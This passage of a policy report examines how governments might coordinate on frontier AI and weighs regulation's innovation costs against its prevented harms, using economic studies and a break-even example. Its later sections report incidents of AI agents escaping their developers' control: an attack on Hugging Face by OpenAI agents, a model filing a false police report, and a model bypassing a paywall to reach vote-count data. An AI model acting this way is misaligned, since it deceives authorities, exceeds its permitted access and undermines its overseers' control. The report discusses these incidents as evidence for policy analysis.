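or about 96%. If China then fails to report a fourth incident, the odds fall by a factor of seven (a dishonest government stays silent 70% of the time and an honest one 10%), to about 4:1. If the race is an assurance game, this sort of evidence could make a larger deal possible. But a clever government might report every minor accident and hide the one that matters.

Narrow deals also tend to be easy to reach because they require little. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans making biological weapons by any means, including with AI. A new promise would add something only if it included duties, such as testing models for the ability to help make such weapons, and governments would then argue about tests again.

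In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). With less than four weeks left, governments have not done so. The only narrow deal so far is the US-China channel, which restricts nothing. Starting small looks like the only approach that both powers will currently accept, but it hasn't yet led to anything bigger.

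### Using trade as pressure

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that Beijing will not accept a deal to pace AI development if the deal keeps China permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, most obviously by cutting off advanced chips, and use that threat to get a deal that binds both sides.

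Suppose, on the scale used in the two-developer example, that racing freely is worth 2 to China and racing without foreign chips is worth 0. If China thinks the United States will carry out its threat with probability *p*, refusing a deal is worth 2 × (1 − *p*). A deal that fixes China in second place might be worth 1, so China would accept it only if *p* were above 50%. For a more equal deal worth 1.5, *p* would only have to be above 25%. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show why a threat works best alongside a fair offer.

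Xi's request for looser chip controls suggests that the United States has something China wants. But Washington has recently approved large sales of advanced chips to China without getting any public promise on safety in return. China can apply pressure too, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports.

Beijing would also have to believe that the throttling would end once it agreed to a deal. But if the threat had held China back, some Americans would want to keep the threat in place.

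The more immediate problem is that a mutual deal would require the United States to slow its own developers, which Trump says he doesn't want to do. Pressure can't bring China into a deal while the American president isn't offering one. It may be more useful to a later administration, if export controls still matter by then.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House thinks rapid global progress may have to wait for a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. The nuclear hotline fits this pattern, since it was set up less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The response to Chernobyl does too. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the accident of 26 April 1986 until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents, and it came into force a month later.

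A crisis doesn't always produce agreement. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic treaty and postponed its rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines. By then the United States had announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization. An AI disaster that one country blamed on another could also lead to slow, partial agreement, or make both countries race harder to protect themselves.

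The Hugging Face attack was a small crisis, and governments responded in proportion. Within five months there were two joint calls for better testing, a Security Council meeting and a US-China channel, but none of these limits developers. This is roughly consistent with Chatham House's argument, though one mild incident isn't enough to tell how governments would respond to a severe one.

Preparation seems to matter a lot. The negotiators of 1986 could work quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before. If AISI's standards and the incident channel have already been drafted when a serious AI accident happens, governments may be able to make them binding within months. Otherwise, officials will have to write rules during the emergency with whichever companies they can reach. Drafting them beforehand is therefore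 worthwhile even for people who are sure that states will only agree after a crisis.

### Companies at the table

Company heads now take part in these talks almost as if they represented states. Altman and Huang attended the G20 ministers' meeting, and Elon Musk joined by video. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) also lists Meta and Google DeepMind among the companies that addressed the meeting. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before announcing his plan, and asked what they were seeing in their research.

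This has made the discussion better informed. Governments can't learn from each other what an unreleased model does, and Delangue could tell the Security Council from experience how American safeguards had hindered a defender. The Paris Call also put companies' and governments' promises in the same document, which makes it easier for each side to remind the other of them. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which will make it harder for the industry to tell governments that competition makes slowing down impossible.

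Critics have raised objections since the first summit, at Bletchley. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil-society representatives there, praised the testing commitments but warned about "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Roytburg similarly argues that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the extensive testing and verification requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic now propose. Exemptions for small developers, like those in Anthropic's plan, would reduce this problem, but only if they survived an international negotiation.

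Hosts also choose who attends. Washington invited executives who oppose early regulation to speak, while the Paris text attracted companies willing to sign it, so each host could present its meeting's conclusions as the view of industry. The chemical manufacturers' pledge in Canberra carried more weight because nearly the whole industry was represented there. The Paris Call lacks such broad support because Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are absent from it.

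It is hard to find a sentence in these texts that company heads clearly changed. Amodei asked for an international notification system on 23 September, but Bessent had already proposed one to China. The G20 statement suits Huang, but the administration shared his views before he spoke. The requests that would burden companies most have made less progress. Delangue wanted companies to share the full records of their agents' actions, but in his guardrails Burnham asks developers only to be "open about what they know".

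## Measuring what is gained in security and lost in innovation

In principles adopted in September 2026, G20 ministers advised governments to count what people lose when they adopt a technology late. That is sensible, but a government considering a rule for frontier AI also has to estimate the harm the rule would prevent, and there is much less evidence on that.

### What belongs in the count

Compliance costs are the easiest to add up. They include staff time, auditors' fees and the computing power used in tests. Companies can document these costs but have an incentive to overstate them. The effect of delay is harder to measure. At recent rates of progress, for example, a 30-day hold might leave users about 16% behind where they would otherwise be. Losses from firms that never started and experiments that nobody ran don't appear in any accounts, so economists have to infer them by comparing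 regulated firms with similar ones not subject to the rule.

Some private losses aren't losses to society. If a delay moves customers from one developer to another, the first loses revenue, but the customers may be nearly as well off.

The benefits are fewer attacks, fewer accidents, and more trust. A hospital that can't judge a model for itself may wait until someone credible has checked it, so a testing rule could make AI spread faster.

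### What earlier rules did to innovation

A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, and take on other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to measure how the rules affect innovation. An unusually large number of firms stay just below 50 employees, and the share of firms that innovate falls sharply there. These firms might have been less inventive anyway, so the economists also examined periods when foreign demand for a firm's products rose for reasons outside its control. Firms generally responded by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

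Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. They estimate a welfare loss equivalent to at least 2.2% of consumption. The rules reduced incremental patents but not radical inventions. That is only slightly reassuring for AI, because a rule on frontier models applies directly to the most ambitious work.

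California's strictest AI duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, so a developer could in principle limit its growth to stay below that threshold. But economists could hardly repeat the French study there, because too few frontier developers have revenues near the threshold.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits what firms may do with personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third disappeared when the law took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47.2%. The paper estimates that consumers will eventually get 32% less benefit from apps than they would have without the law.

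Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and that Google had been removing old and low-quality apps from its store. The decline began nearly two months before the law applied. Apple's store had no similar drop, and Europe accounted for less than 18% of Google Play's revenue.

These objections badly weaken the claim about existing apps. They weaken the claim about new apps somewhat less, because the number that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. If only junk apps had been lost, the number of popular ones should have stayed about the same. But Google had also changed its search results, which could explain part of this drop. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR probably deprived consumers of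 some useful apps, but a third looks too high.

Studies of investment do have a comparison group. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that monthly venture deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that deals led by American investors fell by about 21%. Deals led by European investors fell by about 13%, which was not statistically significant. Two of the four economists had financial support from an outside organisation, Data Catalyst.

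A relative fall can exaggerate the loss to the world. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals, and a law causes investors to move ten of them from Europe to the United States. Europe now has 90 deals and the United States has 110, so Europe has 18% fewer, but the total is unchanged. The 2021 study found similar effects when it compared Europe with countries other than the United States, so deals moving to the United States are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

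The fall in investment was larger in the first six months after the GDPR took effect, when firms were still unsure what counted as compliance. If uncertainty caused much of the damage, a clear AI rule would reduce investment less than a vague one of equal strictness. The American framework for reviewing models, which is unpublished, would then deter more investment than a published one.

Medical devices are a closer parallel to pre-release testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires makers of the riskiest devices, Class III, to get its approval before selling them. Class II devices get a lighter review and most Class I devices get none. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with types it left alone. According to Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, after a move from Class III to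 Class II, inventors filed 15 more patents a year, from a base of eight, and companies introduced 2.3 more devices a year, from a base of 0.5.

Rogers found that severe injuries and failures did not increase. Fiedler calls this evidence mixed and somewhat noisy. ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), which describes earlier results, reports more hospitalisations but no change in deaths. Serious incidents became less common when the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I. One possible reason is that manufacturers have more to fear from lawsuits after the move, because they lose the legal protection that came with FDA review, although this protection is weaker for Class II devices than for Class III.

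This is good evidence against making developers wait for approval of every minor update to a well-understood model. It is much weaker evidence against testing new frontier models, because the FDA relaxed its rules for devices it already knew well. Rogers also finds the case for review before sale stronger for risky, radical technologies. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if it could pay for the damage.

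### When a rule causes invention

In 1991 the economist Michael Porter argued that environmental rules can push firms to innovate. Europe's carbon market, which makes large plants pay for their emissions, is one of the better tests. *Adopt or Innovate* (Calel, 2020) compared about 900 similar British firms, half of which had a plant large enough to fall under the scheme. The regulated firms increased their low-carbon patents and research spending by roughly 20% to 30%. Calel calls the estimates more suggestive than definitive, since few firms file such patents. The earlier *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezlepretre, 2016) found an increase of up to 10% in low-carbon patents and no fall in patents for other technologies.

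When America introduced a market in sulphur pollution permits in 1995, by contrast, power companies responded by buying existing equipment and cleaner coal, and patents for sulphur controls declined. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers and found that environmental rules generally increase green innovation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls the evidence inconclusive, partly because more green patents do not necessarily make a firm more productive.

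A carbon price rewards firms that find ways to emit less. A compute threshold similarly rewards developers that find ways to train a model with less compute, which makes AI cheaper but weakens the threshold. A rule that let developers with stronger safeguards release models earlier would direct effort towards safety instead.

### Estimates of what AI rules cost

The best-known estimate of what the EU's AI Act would cost dates from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that had worked on the European Commission's cost study, replied that the Center had misused the study's upper-bound figure. That figure covered every AI system, although the Act's main duties applied to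 high-risk ones, and included work that companies would have done anyway. According to Tech Monitor, the Commission also rejected the Center's claim that a small business might pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

The figure is still cited despite the criticism. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues the industry's case, also cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, which represents AI companies. That study puts the annual cost at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify it and move some deadlines, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* (2026). The older estimates therefore apply to the Act as it stood before those changes.

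*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), from the free-market think tank AEI, suggests that compliance could cost billions of dollars across the US economy. AEI draws partly on an assessment of rules on automated decisions and cybersecurity. California commissioned that assessment from economists at a consulting firm and a state university.

Industry groups want high cost estimates, and governments that have proposed a law want low ones, so the source of an estimate's funding doesn't prove it wrong. The bigger problem for frontier AI is that these estimates mostly cover businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. They include almost no information on the cost of testing whether a new model can help with biological weapons.

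### Why prevented harm is hard to count

Suppose a rule cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of going fifty years without a catastrophe would then be about 60% with the rule and about 36% without it. Even fifty years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the rule worked, and the technology would be unrecognisable by then.

Prevented events also leave little trace. If a model refuses to help someone make a poison, nobody learns whether that person would have succeeded. The developer has the record of the conversation, but outsiders usually see only what the developer chooses to publish.

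Insurance premiums give a rough price for ordinary risks, but not for a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Companies disclose remote dangers to investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it suggests that no insurer will put a price on one.

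The same complaint, which four nonprofits filed against the leading American developers, describes companies investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of incidents in which AI acted without human control. In one, a model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. In another, a model got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The examples show that such failures happen outside laboratories, and knowing their causes in detail can help other developers avoid them.

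The rising total is much harder to interpret because companies were also searching more. Anthropic, for example, searched its old test runs only after OpenAI had announced the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose a developer finds 10 incidents in 100,000 runs one year and 30 in 600,000 the next. The count has tripled even though the rate has halved. A new duty to report would also raise the count, so a successful rule could look like a failure. A simple total also counts a bypassed paywall the same as an attack by hundreds of agents.

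Incident counts also leave out incidents that nobody notices. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI maintains that it realised it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A less capable victim might not have told anyone about the attack.

Testing a defence directly is more informative than waiting for it to fail. The researchers who ordered disguised influenza fragments from DNA suppliers learned more about screening than they could have from a decade without a synthetic epidemic. Regulators could test AI safeguards this way, using the same attacks each year, but they would still have to guess how many real attackers the safeguards stop.

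### A break-even example

When nobody can measure the benefit of a rule, it helps to ask how large the benefit would have to be. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A rule costs $10 billion in delay and guards against a harm that would cost $500 billion. It pays for itself if it cuts the chance of the harm by more than

$10 billion ÷ $500 billion = 0.02,

or 2 percentage points. Cutting the chance from 5% to 3% would just break even. If the chance was only 1% to begin with, the rule could not pay even if it worked perfectly.

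If the damage is permanent, a much smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify the rule. Suppose the harm costs $500 billion every year forever. At a discount rate of 4%, which values next year's dollar at about 96 cents today, the total is $500 billion ÷ 0.04 = $12.5 trillion, and the rule breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.08 percentage points. The formula also omits another reason for caution, which is that a government that holds back a model can release it next month if the tests go well, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous.

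Delay can also kill people. If waiting postpones a medical advance and 2,000 people die as a result, valuing each life at $10 million (American agencies use somewhat higher values) adds $20 billion to the rule's cost. To justify its total cost, the rule then has to cut the chance of the harm by 6 percentage points. If the harm would itself kill 100,000 people, and the $500 billion didn't include those deaths, the cost of the harm rises by $1 trillion and the required cut falls back to 2 points.

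| Illustrative case | Cost of the rule | Cost of the harm | Cut in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | $10 billion | $500 billion | 2 points |
| Damage repeats every year for ever | $10 billion | $12.5 trillion | 0.08 points |
| Delay costs 2,000 lives | $30 billion | $500 billion | 6 points |
| Delay costs 2,000 lives and the harm would cost 100,000 | $30 billion | $1.5 trillion | 2 points |

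People who discuss only the patients waiting for a drug can reach the opposite conclusion about a rule from people who discuss only the victims of a possible attack. Delaying a frontier model causes deaths only if the models doctors already have could not do the same work.

A rule that binds only one developer may barely change the risk, and would then fail the example's test however little it slowed innovation. Anthropic's six-week delay, for instance, might postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. People's estimates of the starting risk also differ by far more than 2 points. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Someone who agrees needs a rule to remove only about a twelfth of the danger, while someone who thinks the chance is 1% will reject the same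 rule.

### Three views of the trade-off

Regulation can reduce innovation, as the French labour rules did and the GDPR probably did. But the carbon market shows that a rule can also encourage useful invention, and the FDA's experience suggests that makers sometimes improve safety when review gets lighter. Jensen Huang's remark that trust and innovation are not in conflict goes further than this evidence supports. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* argues more carefully that precise rules with clear responsibilities can strengthen both trust and competitiveness.

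There is little evidence that rules create trust and that this trust then spreads a technology. If the effect were strong, the GDPR should have made people keener to use apps. App downloads did rise by about 16% in the year around its introduction, according to the Oxford researchers, but they might have risen anyway. Janßen and colleagues estimate that usage will end up 31% lower than it would have been without the regulation. Neither figure isolates the effect of trust. Safety and innovation can support each other under a well-designed rule, but a government shouldn't assume that greater trust will make up for any innovation the rule prevents.

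Most economists would start from the view that safety and innovation conflict and that governments must trade one against the other. This view fits the studies better, as long as "conflict" doesn't mean that every safety rule is expensive. Its weakness is that the numbers are so uncertain that an official could use them to justify almost any decision. The answer also depends heavily on who does the calculation. If the harm in the example would cost the developer only $50 billion, with the public bearing the rest, the developer would accept the $10 billion delay only if it cut the risk by at least 20 percentage points, while the public would accept it for a cut of 2. This is a good reason for governments to make the decision, even when the company understands the technology better.

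Some nonprofits consider the possible harm from more capable AI too great to accept in exchange for innovation. On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition law. They ask the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best at the time of filing, and from letting AI run research towards such systems by itself, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They argue that the companies don't understand their own systems, have no reliable way to control them, and admit that the systems could cause a catastrophe.

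The admissions are some evidence of danger, because companies seldom exaggerate the dangers of their own products. But some are old or imprecise. Sam Altman's remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world dates from 2015, and Amodei's one-in-four estimate includes outcomes less extreme than extinction.

Even people willing to weigh lives against money can make a case for stopping AI development. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, so a freeze that cost $8 trillion would break even if it cut the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. Agencies never meant their value of a life to be used this way, but anyone who takes extinction seriously will get a similar answer from most reasonable figures. But stakes this large can justify nearly anything. Someone could use the same arithmetic to demand faster AI development, on the grounds that it might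 prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone.

The argument depends on whether a freeze would reduce the risk. The court order would bind five American developers. Chinese open-weight models were recently only months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks, so other developers might reach the frozen level within a year, although they would probably progress more slowly without American models to learn from. The order would also leave in place the models behind every incident in the complaint, since the incidents all happened before the filing. A judge would have to decide whether a model that is better at medicine but no better at hacking counts as "more capable."

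A freeze would still have the clear benefit of letting researchers keep studying how today's models misbehave, as Amodei wants, while the companies' most capable models stayed the same.
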